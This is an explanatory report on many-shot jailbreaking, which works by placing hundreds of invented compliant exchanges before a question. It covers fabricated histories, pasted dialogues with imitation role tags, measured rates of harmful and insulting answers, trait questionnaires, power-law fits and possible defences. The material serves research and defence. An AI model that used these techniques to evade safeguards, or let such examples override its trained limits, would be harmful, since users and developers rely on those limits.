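# How many examples and long contexts shift a language model's persona

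## Personas, context windows and learning from examples

Many-shot conditioning changes a language model's behavior by putting dozens or hundreds of example exchanges before a question. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, used it to get several commercial models to answer questions their developers had trained them to refuse. A long conversation can also change a model's behavior, even without planted examples.

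### A chat is one transcript

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which can be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, 100 tokens make about 60 to 80 English words. To produce an answer, the software picks one token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete.

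A chat works in the same way. The whole conversation sits in one document, where special markers called role tags separate the developer's standing instructions (the system), the person's words (the user) and the model's words (the assistant). According to *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), a model learns in training that system text carries authority, that assistant text usually follows the user's instructions within the developer's limits, and that user text can contain anything, from typing errors to harmful requests.

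A chat model's only memory of earlier turns is this document, and each new answer depends on all of it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in its documentation that its interface for developers is stateless by default, so every request must carry the full conversation so far. It adds that earlier turns "don't necessarily need to actually originate from Claude", and calls such turns synthetic assistant messages.

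A developer can write both sides of a conversation and send it to the model as if it had taken place. This is called a fabricated history, because it attributes earlier turns to the model that the model did not produce. Developers have ordinary uses for it, such as showing the model what format its answers should take. The model may have been very unlikely to write a fabricated turn, but it receives that turn as tokens under the assistant tag, just like a real one, with no label to distinguish the two. Anil and colleagues noted that the consumer applications ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let people insert such turns, so the plain form of their method needed developer access. A person can still paste an invented dialogue with imitation tags into a single message, and Ackerman and Panickssery tested that variant too.

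### Where the default assistant comes from

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of books, news articles, computer code and forum threads. One example in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) is a short story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, a model needs some representation of what each of them knows and wants, and to continue a forum thread it needs the same for several quarrelling strangers. After pre-training, a model can therefore continue text in the manner of many characters, real and fictional, and has no settled character of its own.

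Researchers first made base language models act as assistants using only example conversations in the context, before anyone used such examples to displace the assistant character. Marks and colleagues recount that Askell and colleagues (2021) placed fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. Each showed a helpful assistant, so the most probable continuation was another helpful answer.

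Post-training, the second stage, changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities. Developers feed in dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust the weights to make the answers they prefer more probable and the answers they dislike less probable. This produces the default assistant, a helpful and even-tempered character that appears even when the text contains no examples or description of it.

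Marks and colleagues argue that post-training selects and refines one character from the many that pre-training made available. Some of the evidence comes from models' activations, the numbers that pass through a network while it writes an answer. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three openly available models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer 240 questions while playing 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters at one end to evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant lay within 3 percent of the full range from the consultants' end, but fell somewhere in the middle on the next nine directions. When the researchers pushed activations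 away from the assistant's end, the models became more likely to take on another role completely and to stop identifying themselves as AI systems.

Lu and colleagues also ran the same texts through the version of Gemma that had not gone through post-training, and found nearly the same directions. This supports the idea that the range of characters exists before the assistant does. Gemma is only one mid-sized model, so the result may not carry over to the largest systems. *Story Imprinting* (2026) adds a different kind of evidence by showing that assistants can absorb traits when trained only on third-person stories about human characters who resemble them.

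Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training steers a model towards the assistant's region but "only loosely tethers" it there. This is because post-training changes the probabilities with which a model continues a dialogue, but those probabilities still depend on the dialogue. Assistant-like answers become very likely after the sort of text that developers trained on. The model can still continue other characters, and a transcript full of another character's answers is also evidence about what comes next. Marks and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues (2025), who found directions in the activations for traits such as sycophancy. System prompts, example answers in the context and further training all shifted a model along these directions.

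### Personas, stated values and shots

In this report, a persona is the character a model's answers express through its traits, stated values and manner. These don't always change together. Lu and colleagues found that a model told to be a lawyer would often offer legal advice but still introduce itself as a language model, and they graded such answers separately from those in which it fully took on the role.

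Stated values are what a model says it values or would do when asked. For example, Lu and colleagues ask how the model views people who take credit for others' work. If the model says it disapproves, that is a stated value. A questionnaire does not measure conduct, such as whether the same model gives proper credit when it drafts a report. Much of the research on personas relies on questionnaires because they are easy to run and score.

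A shot is an example exchange, a question with its answer, placed in the context. Suppose a developer writes four shots about a harbour town, all in the same gruff voice. One answers a question about the ferry with "Eight. Don't be late." Another answers a question about soup at the café with "It's a café, isn't it?" The developer then asks whether the museum opens on Sundays. By default, a chat model would reply in full, friendly sentences and perhaps offer further help. After the four shots, it will probably reply with something like "One till five. Bring cash," even though nobody instructed it to be gruff.

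In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by text in its context, with no change to its weights. The term became common with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3. The paper compared giving the model an instruction alone (zero-shot), an instruction with one example (one-shot), and as many examples as fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). Across 42 benchmarks, accuracy rose with model size in all three conditions, and the increase with size was steeper when the prompt included examples.

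Examples can teach a model a task without stating it. Ackerman and Panickssery gave a model rows of sixteen ones and zeros, each followed by sixteen "evens" and "odds", without explaining the rule. In preliminary tests, the model performed better with more rows, up to a point. Google's *Long context*, a guide for developers, describes a test with a much longer context, in which a Gemini model received a 500-page grammar of Kalamang, a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers, along with a dictionary and about 400 translated sentences. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials.

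The gruff reply about the museum has more than one possible explanation. The model may only have continued a pattern of clipped sentences, or it may have represented a gruff speaker, in which case one would expect it to be gruff in very different kinds of answers too. Marks and colleagues do not know whether the assistant character accounts for all of a system's goal-directed behaviour, or whether the network could have aims of its own behind any character it produces. Neither a changed answer nor a changed score on a questionnaire about values settles that question. The examples do not change the weights, so a new conversation without them starts again from the default assistant.

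### How much text fits

The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, measured in tokens, and it limits the number of shots. Windows were small for years, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that the longest grew about thirtyfold a year from mid-2023, based on data up to June 2025. The table uses Epoch's figures for the first five models and a figure from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's page on its flagship model, for the last. The right-hand column divides each window by 100 tokens, the assumed length of a short exchange.

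| Model | Date | Context window (tokens) | Short exchanges that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | June 2023 | 4,000 | 40 |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Claude 2.1 | November 2023 | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 2,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | late 2026 | 1,050,000 | about 10,000 |

After 2024, the context windows of the leading models stopped growing at that pace. In *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, Williams gave an 80 percent chance that they would stay around one million tokens, which is their usual size in late 2026. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one million for all four of the company's current models, and AI Toolbox, a third-party website, gives 1,048,576 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Larger windows exist outside the leading models. SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only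 promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026) reports that a start-up launched a model with one in July.

A large context window does not guarantee that a model uses its contents well. According to SiliconANGLE, most leading models begin to degrade at a few hundred thousand tokens. Epoch measured the input length up to which models stayed at 80 percent accuracy on two long-context benchmarks. Llama 4 Scout, which has a ten-million-token window, reached about 460 tokens, while the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has a one-million-token window, reached roughly 877,000. These benchmarks test whether a model can use the information in a long text, not whether a thousand earlier answers will influence its next one. A model may still pick up the style of those answers even when it loses details.

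Cost is not a major obstacle either. At OpenAI's listed price of 10 dollars per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, a thousand short exchanges cost about a dollar.

### Measuring how likely an answer is

Anil and colleagues measured the effect of examples partly by recording the probability that the model assigned to a given answer, because counting how many sampled answers show the new persona works badly when the behaviour is rare. If added examples raise the probability of an answer from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the answer becomes a hundred times more likely, but a hundred samples will almost certainly not include it in either case.

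They report it as the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability. The natural logarithm of a number is the power to which one must raise e, about 2.718, to get that number. It is negative for probabilities below 1, so the minus sign makes the NLL positive. An answer with probability 1 has an NLL of 0, while a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 nats, 0.1 gives 2.3, and 0.01 gives 4.6. A lower NLL means a more likely answer, and each halving of the probability adds 0.69. In the example above, the step from one in a million to one in ten thousand lowers the NLL from 13.8 to 9.2, which is easy to see on a chart.

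Logarithms also suit text because they turn products into sums, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each make an answer with a probability of about one in a thousand and an NLL of 6.9. Long answers have high NLLs even when they are natural, because any particular wording of a paragraph is improbable. To compare answers of different lengths, Ackerman and Panickssery divide the NLL by the number of tokens.

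For a context with *n* shots, Anil and colleagues define the measure as

NLL = E[ −log P(a\* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q\*) ]

Here q₁ and a₁ are the first example question and its answer, qₙ and aₙ are the last, q\* is the final question, and a\* is the answer being tested. The vertical bar means "given", and E is the average over many random draws of examples and final questions. With no examples, the formula measures how unlikely the default assistant is to answer a\*.

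Because the measure averages logarithms, it gives great weight to improbable answers. If a model gives one test answer a probability of 0.5 and another a probability of 0.0001, the average NLL is 4.95, the same as for two answers at 0.007 each, although the model would produce the first answer half the time. The measure also covers only one wording of each answer, and a model can express the same persona in many others. Ackerman and Panickssery therefore treat it as a proxy for the chance of an inappropriate reply and also have other models judge the actual replies. Finally, it can be computed only if a company lets outsiders see the model's probabilities. Google DeepMind's models did not allow this, so Anil and colleagues had to leave them out of their comparison.

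## What happens to a model after hundreds of examples

In 2023, Rao and colleagues proposed getting around a chat model's training by including in its context a few exchanges in which an assistant breaks the rules, and Wei and colleagues studied the method. Once context windows had grown, Anil and colleagues extended it to hundreds of exchanges. They released a first version of their paper in April 2024 and published it later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

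In each experiment, the researchers gave the model some number of examples of an assistant behaving in an unwanted way, followed by a new question, and looked at its answer. A trained chat model will not write such examples, so most of them came from an unreleased model that follows instructions but was never trained to refuse harmful ones. The researchers tested Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, except when comparing developers.

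To isolate the effect of adding shots, the researchers drew one long run of shots for each test question and made the shorter versions by dropping shots from the beginning. The same questions appear at every length, so a higher rate at 128 shots than at 8 cannot come from an easier set of questions.

### Three kinds of unwanted answer

For the first test set, Anil and colleagues generated about 10,000 harmful requests that would violate the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They sorted the requests by topic and read 200 from each topic to check that a direct answer would be harmful. The results cover violence and hate, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. The examples in the prompt show an assistant complying with requests that the default assistant refuses.

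The second set consists of questionnaires about character traits, from a collection that Perez and colleagues published in 2022 with *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Each item is a yes-or-no question about whether the model would make a given statement. Anil and colleagues concentrated on psychopathy and added narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), a wish to acquire resources, and the belief that the end justifies the means, with 2,000 items for each trait.

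The third set pairs 568 harmless questions, on subjects such as guitars and Cantonese opera, with answers that insult the person who asked. People had written the questions to help train a helpful assistant. Nothing in the final question calls for rudeness, so a rude reply can only come from the examples before it.

For each set, the researchers measured how often the model gave the unwanted answer and the NLL of unwanted answers prepared in advance. Claude 2.0 itself graded the replies in a separate conversation, and its verdicts on harmful requests matched human labels in about 98 percent of 2,000 cases. For the insults, the researchers asked whether a reply contained anything rude, mean or irreverent. A flippant joke could meet that standard, so the insult rates may be slightly too high.

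### How fast the rates rise

The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that Claude 2.0 answered harmfully, by topic and number of shots.

| Shots | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
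| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

Every percentage corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 256, so an entry of 0.4 probably means one harmful answer to 256 questions. With up to eight shots, the model therefore behaved almost exactly as its developer intended. The rates began to rise sharply on all four topics somewhere between 16 and 64 shots.

Anil and colleagues found that after 205 shots, the longest run in their table, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to only about two in five questions about violence and hate. They write that the method does not work at all with 5 shots and works consistently with 256. For harmful requests, the first claim is accurate but the second is generous. Insults took far fewer shots. About eight made more than half of the replies insulting, and with 256 more than nine in ten were.

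The longest inputs with harmful requests ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, and the researchers saw no plateau in the rate. Three of the four columns are consistent with that. The discrimination column rose only three points between 128 and 205 shots, after gaining 31 points between 64 and 128, but with 256 questions a three-point difference is about what chance would produce. Any rate has to level off at or below 100 percent, so the more useful observation is that none of the four fell as the text grew longer. A million-token window can hold about fourteen times as much text as the longest of these inputs.

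On long answers, the average NLL of a prepared harmful answer was between roughly 400 and 560 nats with 1 to 64 shots. An NLL of 400 nats corresponds to a probability with more than 170 zeros after the decimal point. Yet at 64 shots the model was already giving harmful answers to between a seventh and a third of the questions. Both results can be true because the NLL covers only one exact wording of each answer. The NLL fell as a power law as shots accumulated, including over the first dozen shots, where the counts in the table are too close to zero to show any change.

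A separate part of the team, using its own code, then tested the method on the 200 standard behaviours in HarmBench, a public benchmark for comparing ways of getting models to misbehave (Mazeika et al., 2024). The behaviours range from cybercrime to harassment. Claude 2.0 had been one of the most resistant models. The best earlier method, in which a second language model attacks the target through dialogue, had succeeded on 2 percent of the behaviours. With 128 shots, the new method succeeded on 31 percent, and on about 40 percent when the team also used phrasings from other attacks.

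HarmBench's own grader produced the 2 percent rate, while GPT-4 graded the many-shot run, which could distort the comparison. The two graders agreed on 91 percent of 200,000 sample answers, and when they disagreed, GPT-4 usually judged the answer harmless, so the switch probably lowered the many-shot rate. The team warns against reading anything into differences between HarmBench's categories, because those with the lowest rates also had the fewest distinct behaviours and so contributed the fewest examples to the context.

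### The same experiment on open models

Outsiders could not repeat these experiments exactly because Claude 2.0, the code and much of the data are proprietary. The paper also gives no error bars, on the grounds that a fixed computing budget was better used to cover many test sets than to measure one very precisely. Replications on models that anyone can download therefore provide some useful evidence.

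Ackerman and Panickssery ran one on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has eight billion parameters. The check is not fully independent, because Panickssery also co-wrote the original paper. The model's window of 8,192 tokens limited them to 48 shots, and to 28 on one set with longer answers. They reused the insults and took harmful requests from three other collections. For each condition they generated 100 answers, always picking the most probable next token to avoid randomness, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judge whether each answer was appropriate. The table gives the percentage of answers from the unmodified model that were judged inappropriate. Where there are two numbers, the judges differed.

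| Test set | No shots | 4 shots | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 2 | 42 | 96–97 (48 shots) |
| Harmful requests, first collection | 5–8 | 4–7 | 44–46 (48 shots) |
| Harmful requests, second collection | 1 | 6–7 | 29 (48 shots) |
| Harmful requests, third collection | 1–2 | 3 | 21–22 (28 shots) |

Like Claude 2.0, the small model starts producing insults after far fewer shots than harmful answers. Four shots took it almost halfway on insults but had almost no effect on harmful requests. Its rates at 48 shots fall in the same broad range as Claude 2.0's between 32 and 64 shots, but the questions differ, so the similarity is only weak evidence about which model resists better.

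The speeds may differ partly because developers train models directly and heavily to refuse dangerous requests. Few training conversations are likely to have required a model to hold back an insult when somebody asked about guitars, so politeness there may rest more on habit than on specific training. The published results do not test this explanation. A simpler one is that an insult is easier to copy than a detailed and relevant harmful answer.

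Outsiders can't know whether a commercial model could produce a behaviour before training suppressed it. For *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) therefore ran controlled experiments on synthetic data. They took a capability that a model demonstrably had, trained the model to suppress it, and then tried to bring it back with examples. They also ran many-shot tests on real instruction-tuned models. They report that, in all cases, a formula that treats examples as evidence predicted the conditions under which the suppressed behaviour returned. This helps explain why a few dozen short exchanges can undo so much training. The examples don't need to teach the model anything, because it could already produce the behaviour and training had only made it less likely to do so.

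### The trait questionnaires

The trait tests come closest to measuring a persona, and they gave the largest effects. With more than 128 shots, Claude 2.0 gave the answer that fits the trait close to 100 percent of the time on each of the questionnaires for narcissism, Machiavellianism, resource acquisition and "ends justify means". On psychopathy, Anil and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, and around 128 shots were enough to make all five models, from four developers, choose the psychopathic answer nearly every time. Only this questionnaire allows a comparison between developers. For harmful requests and insults, Anil and colleagues give rates only for Claude 2.0.

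A yes/no answer is a single word, so its NLL gives the probability of the answer itself, not just of one wording. Yes/no items are also short enough to test Llama 2, which has a context window of only about 4,000 tokens.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, repeated the trait tests on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 questions per trait. They tested 25 different numbers of shots from 0 to 128, averaging over 100 random draws of examples at each. Besides psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, they included two outlooks that are not obviously harmful, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For all five, the probability of the trait answer barely changed over the first few shots, rose quickly as it passed one half, and then leveled off at a high value. The rise came later for narcissism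 than for the others.

Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, two models of similar size from other developers, followed curves of the same shape. Llama-3.1-70B, which is almost nine times the size of the 8B version, began to match the trait after only a few examples. Anil and colleagues had also found that larger models tend to need fewer examples.

Bigelow and colleagues chose traits that a model would rarely show by default and that they expected it to adopt almost completely within 128 shots, so the near-total adoption is partly a selection effect. The results show that many-shot conditioning can move a small model from one end of a questionnaire to the other, but they don't show how many traits this would work for. On a different kind of task, described below, the model needed far more examples.

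### A character or an answering habit

To get from near zero to near 100 percent, the model has to read each new statement and sort it correctly. A model that had only learned to say "yes" from 128 examples would score 50 percent, because "yes" fits the trait for half of the statements in each set and "no" fits it for the other half. A model that answered at random would also score 50 percent. The model could not rely on the order of the answers either, because the researchers shuffled the items.

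Correct sorting still doesn't prove that the model is answering as a character, because at least three things could produce it. The model might represent a callous speaker and answer as that speaker would. It might have picked up a rule about content, such as agreeing with cold-sounding statements and rejecting kind-sounding ones. Or it might have learned to reverse its own first answer, which would work because a default assistant rejects nearly every psychopathic statement and endorses nearly every considerate one. All three give the same answer to almost every item on a psychopathy questionnaire, so even a high score can't distinguish them.

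Models can learn a reversal that doesn't reflect any personality, which makes the third possibility more plausible. Bigelow and colleagues showed this by having a model label financial news sentences as positive, neutral or negative. The labels in the examples were swapped, so sentences with one tone always received the label for another. Llama-3.1-8B learned the swapped labels, though it needed substantially more examples than it did for the personality traits.

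The difference in speed is some evidence that the trait examples draw on something the model already has. If the model had to build an arbitrary rule in both cases, the two tasks would probably take similar numbers of shots. Callous speakers are familiar from its training text, unlike people who label good financial news with the wrong word. But the sentiment task also has three labels instead of two, and its sentences come from a specialised field. A simple rule about cold and kind statements would also be quicker to learn than a scrambled set of labels, even if no character were involved. I think the evidence is at most suggestive that the model is adopting a character rather than learning a rule about tone.

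The design of the trait tests makes broader conclusions harder to draw. In most of their experiments, Anil and colleagues took the examples and the final question from the same source. For example, a model sees 128 items from a psychopathy questionnaire and then answers item 129. Its answer shows that it can continue the questionnaire consistently, but not whether it would write a colder letter of condolence or give worse advice to somebody in debt.

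The insult examples give slightly better evidence that the model infers a character, because the model writes free text and its manner changes even on questions unrelated to manners, such as cooking. A yes/no score could not reveal this change. But the model would produce the same result if it only added abuse to whatever it would have said anyway. Neither set includes a test that combines the two, such as insults followed by a trait questionnaire, or psychopathic answers followed by an ordinary request for help. If a model that had seen only rude replies about guitars then endorsed callous statements, an inferred character would be the natural explanation, since nothing in the examples would have taught it which statements to endorse.

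There is some evidence on a smaller generalization, from some topics of harmful request to others. Examples on a wide range of topics carried over to a topic they did not include, but examples on a single topic did not. The model may have inferred from the varied examples that the speaker is generally compliant, or it may have learned a broader rule about answering.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

All the many-shot measurements described so far, including those in the 2026 paper by Bigelow and colleagues, concern models released in 2024 or earlier. Comparable public figures for newer models appear to be scarce. After finding the effect, Anil and colleagues presented the method and what they knew about defences at a meeting with many other providers. The leading laboratories have probably acted on this information, but it is difficult to judge from outside how much has changed.

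The closest independent evidence concerns safeguards in general. *AI Security Leaderboard* (August 2026) reports a search for universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that succeed more than 75 percent of the time in at least one area of misuse. Testers used random search and also had experts guide how the attacks were put together. Neither method found any for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The searches found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about ten times as many with expert guidance as with random search.

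So the best-defended models of 2026 resist determined attempts to extract dangerous answers, while others of the same generation do not. This result is less informative about many-shot conditioning, because the 75 percent threshold for a universal jailbreak is high. Claude 2.0, with 205 examples in its context, answered 72.7 percent of the requests about deception harmfully, which would have fallen just short. A model could yield to long runs of examples quite often and still score zero on the test. The headline figures also count successful attacks, so they do not show how a model's behaviour changes as examples accumulate.

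A current model might be almost impossible to push into dangerous answers and still take on another character's stated values after a hundred examples. Developers can place filters around a model that block dangerous text even if the model writes it. Such a filter would stop a recipe for a weapon, but not a "yes" to a callous statement or a surly reply about guitars. On the other hand, the training that makes refusals more robust may also make the default assistant persona harder to displace in general.

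Cost can't explain the shortage of figures. At GPT-6 Astra's list price, a trait question with 128 short examples costs at most about 13 cents, and a full questionnaire of 1,000 items about 130 dollars. A tester would not need access to the model's probabilities, because the shift on these items in 2023 models was so nearly complete that counting the answers was enough to see it.

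## The power law between number of examples and effect

With up to eight examples, Claude 2.0 gave almost no harmful answers, and after that the rate climbed steeply. The NLL of such answers fell smoothly from the first example onwards. Anil and colleagues found that one formula described this fall on all three of their test sets:

NLL(n) = C n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of shots. Researchers estimate the constants C, α and K from measurements, separately for each model and set of questions. A power law is a relationship in which one quantity changes as a fixed power of another, and here that power is −α.

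### What the three constants do

K is the lower limit that the NLL approaches as the number of shots grows. If K is zero, the model becomes almost certain to give the answer after enough shots. K must be well above zero for long free-text answers, because any one wording of a paragraph stays improbable.

C is the height of the curve above the floor at one shot, where n^(−α) equals 1, so the intercept is C + K, or C when K is zero. Anil and colleagues describe the intercept as a measure of how likely the behaviour is with no examples, which is only roughly right. At n = 0 the formula gives an infinite NLL, and so a probability of zero, while a real model gives every answer some small probability.

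The slope, α, sets how fast the curve falls. Doubling the number of shots multiplies the first term by 2^(−α), which is 0.71 when α is 0.5 and 0.5 when α is 1. Adding 1 shot to a prompt that has 1 therefore shrinks that term by the same proportion as adding 128 shots to a prompt that has 128.

When K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

log NLL = log C − α log n

This is the equation of a straight line, so on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes (a log-log chart), the points lie on a line that starts at C and drops with steepness α. On the psychopathy questionnaire, Anil and colleagues found such a line for each of the five models once there were enough shots.

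When K is positive, the line flattens as the NLL nears its floor, K. The line's steepness is α × (1 − K/NLL). For example, the steepness is α/2 when the NLL is twice the floor.

### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented, using C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0. They are for a one-word answer, so the NLL gives the probability of the behaviour itself.

| Shots | NLL | Probability of the answer |
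|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 64 | 1 | 36.8% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 60.7% |
| 1,024 | 0.25 | 77.9% |

The NLL halves every time the number of shots quadruples. If a tester asks 20 questions at each length and counts the unwanted answers, she will probably see none at 1 or 4 shots, two or three at 16, about seven at 64, and about twelve at 256. From her counts, the model seems completely unaffected until somewhere after the first few examples.

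The underlying curve had no sudden jump. The largest relative change came between 1 and 4 shots, when the answer became about 55 times more likely. The NLL shows this change, but the tester's counts could not.

The formula also determines where the apparent jump occurs. If K is zero and the chart has a logarithmic axis for shots, the probability rises fastest where the NLL equals 1, a probability of about 37 percent, whatever the values of C and α. In the example this happens at 64 shots, where each doubling adds about 12 percentage points. Bigelow and colleagues found the same late, quick rise on their trait questionnaires, but they derive their curves from a different formula that treats each example as evidence.

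### How many shots a given effect takes

The formula can be turned around to give the number of shots needed to bring the NLL down to a target t. With K = 0, start from t = C n^(−α), divide by C, and raise both sides to the power −1/α:

n = (C/t)^(1/α)

Reaching t = 1, a probability of 37 percent, takes 8², or 64, shots when C = 8 and α = 0.5. Doubling C to 16 raises the number to 256. Halving α to 0.25 while keeping C at 8 raises it to 8⁴, or 4,096.

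Doubling C multiplies the number of shots needed by a fixed factor, 2^(1/α), which is 4 here. Halving α squares the number of shots. The difference is small when a few examples are enough, but very large when the model already needs hundreds. If developers can find a change to training that lowers α, it will therefore help them much more than one that raises C.

If the NLL has a floor K above zero, the formula becomes n = (C/(t − K))^(1/α). If K is 0.5 in the example, reaching an NLL of 1 takes 256 shots instead of 64. If K is 1 or more, no number of shots is enough. Anil and colleagues therefore say that an effective defence could reduce the slope or raise K on harmful tasks.

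### What the measured curves look like

Measuring the NLL takes little compute, because a model processing a prompt computes a probability for every token given all the tokens before it. One pass over a prompt with 128 shots therefore gives the probability of the first answer after no earlier examples, of the second after one, and so on up to the last. Anil and colleagues measured the NLL this way and averaged the values over many shuffled prompts.

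C and K depend on the length of the answers, because the NLL adds up over tokens. For example, the prepared harmful answers stayed between about 400 and 560 nats from 1 to 64 shots. A straight line within that band on a log-log chart can have a slope of at most about 0.08, because the high floor for long answers hides most of the slope. Even a drop from 500 to 450 nats, which looks small on such a chart, multiplies the probability of an answer by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21.

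On the yes/no trait questions, where the answer's wording adds nothing to the NLL, the NLL fell by several powers of ten over a similar number of shots. Slopes read off a chart can therefore be compared only between answers of the same kind. Ackerman and Panickssery found the same power-law shape in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They divided the NLL by the number of tokens, which, for answers of equal length, rescales C and K but doesn't change α.

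The slopes were similar for answers of the same kind. Claude 2.0's curves for the four topics of harmful request fell at about the same rate, although the topics have little in common. Changing the labels that mark who is speaking barely changed the slope of the insult curve, but it shifted the intercept so that insults became more likely.

Anil and colleagues found the same pattern on harmless tasks. The NLL of the right answer fell as a power law with the number of examples on all six public question sets they tested: LogiQA (logical reasoning), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), TriviaQA (general knowledge), and CommonsenseQA and CREAK (both everyday knowledge). They also cite Xiong and colleagues (2023), who found that a model's average error on ordinary text fell as a power law with the amount of text before it.

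Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that many-shot conditioning uses the same machinery as ordinary in-context learning. If so, developers would struggle to remove one without damaging the other. The inference is reasonable, but the shape alone is weak evidence because many unrelated processes produce power laws. The comparison also involves two models, since the harmless tasks ran on the base model for Claude 2.0 and most of the harmful ones ran on Claude 2.0 itself. A stronger test would look for interventions that change the slope on harmless tasks and check whether the slope on unwanted behaviour changes too.

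### A toy model that produces a power law

To see why a power law might arise at all, Anil and colleagues worked out the mathematics of a very simplified network. Language models contain attention heads, components that collect information from earlier tokens and pass it to a later one, with a weight for each earlier token. The toy network works in three stages:

1. The early layers gather the information in each shot onto the last token of that shot.
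2. A single attention head gives equal weight to all those last tokens, so its output is the average of what it would take from each shot.
3. The remaining layers combine this average with the final question and produce the answer.

Call the contribution of the first shot v₁, of the second v₂, and so on. The head's output after n shots is

hₙ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

The shots are random draws from a large pool, so on average hₙ equals v, the mean over the whole pool. The typical distance between hₙ and v shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

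Let f(h) be the probability that the remaining layers give to the unwanted answer when the head's output is h. For simplicity, treat h as a single number, although in a real network it is a long list of numbers. If hₙ is close to v, a Taylor expansion (an approximation of a smooth curve by its value, steepness and curvature at one point) gives

f(hₙ) ≈ f(v) + f′(v) (hₙ − v) + ½ f″(v) (hₙ − v)²

Now average over all the ways of drawing the shots. The middle term vanishes, because hₙ falls above v and below it by equal amounts on average. The squared distance in the last term averages σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single shot's contribution. This leaves

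average of f(hₙ) ≈ f(v) + f″(v) σ² / (2n)

The gap between the probability and its final value f(v) therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n, a power law with an exponent of 1. If f(v) is not zero, the NLL approaches its limit at the same rate. The published expansion omits the factor of one half in front of the curvature term, which affects the size of the gap but not the exponent.

Anil and colleagues suggest another possible source of the same exponent. Every input begins with a special token that marks the start of the text, and the head always gives it some weight. If that weight is s times the weight of one shot, the start token gets s/(n + s) of the attention, which also falls as 1/n. Adding examples therefore gradually reduces the influence of the start token, which is unrelated to them.

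In the averaging argument, the head's output is already right on average after one shot, and further shots only make it less noisy. The formula doesn't determine whether adding shots makes the unwanted answer more or less likely, since that depends on the sign of the curvature. The start-token argument fits the experiments better in this respect, because in it the examples gain influence as their number grows.

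Fitted slopes need not equal 1, because the toy network's result assumes a single head with perfectly even attention and holds only when n is large. The slope strongly affects how many shots are needed in practice. In the invented example above, a slope of 1 would bring the NLL to 1 after 8 shots instead of 64. Anil and colleagues left testing these mechanisms to future work.

### The bounded power law

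The plain formula goes wrong at very small numbers of shots, because it heads for infinity as n approaches zero. An appendix to *Many-shot Jailbreaking* proposes a bounded version:

NLL(n) = C (1 + n/m)^(−α) + K

The new constant m is the number of shots at which the curve begins to bend. With no shots, the NLL is finite and equals C + K. When n is much larger than m, the 1 hardly matters and the formula is close to the ordinary power law. With the invented values C = 8, α = 0.5, K = 0 and m = 10, the NLL is still 7.6 after one shot and takes 630 shots to reach 1.

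Anil and colleagues fitted this formula to results from the psychopathy questionnaire for a family of models older than Claude 2.0, and it fit well even with few shots. They concede that this may be only because the formula has an extra constant to adjust. Arora and colleagues tested that possibility by comparing the power law, the bounded law and the logistic curve, a closely related S-shaped formula. They used seven released models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, and small models that they had trained from scratch on synthetic data. The table gives the typical error in the predicted probabilities, as a percentage of the average probability.

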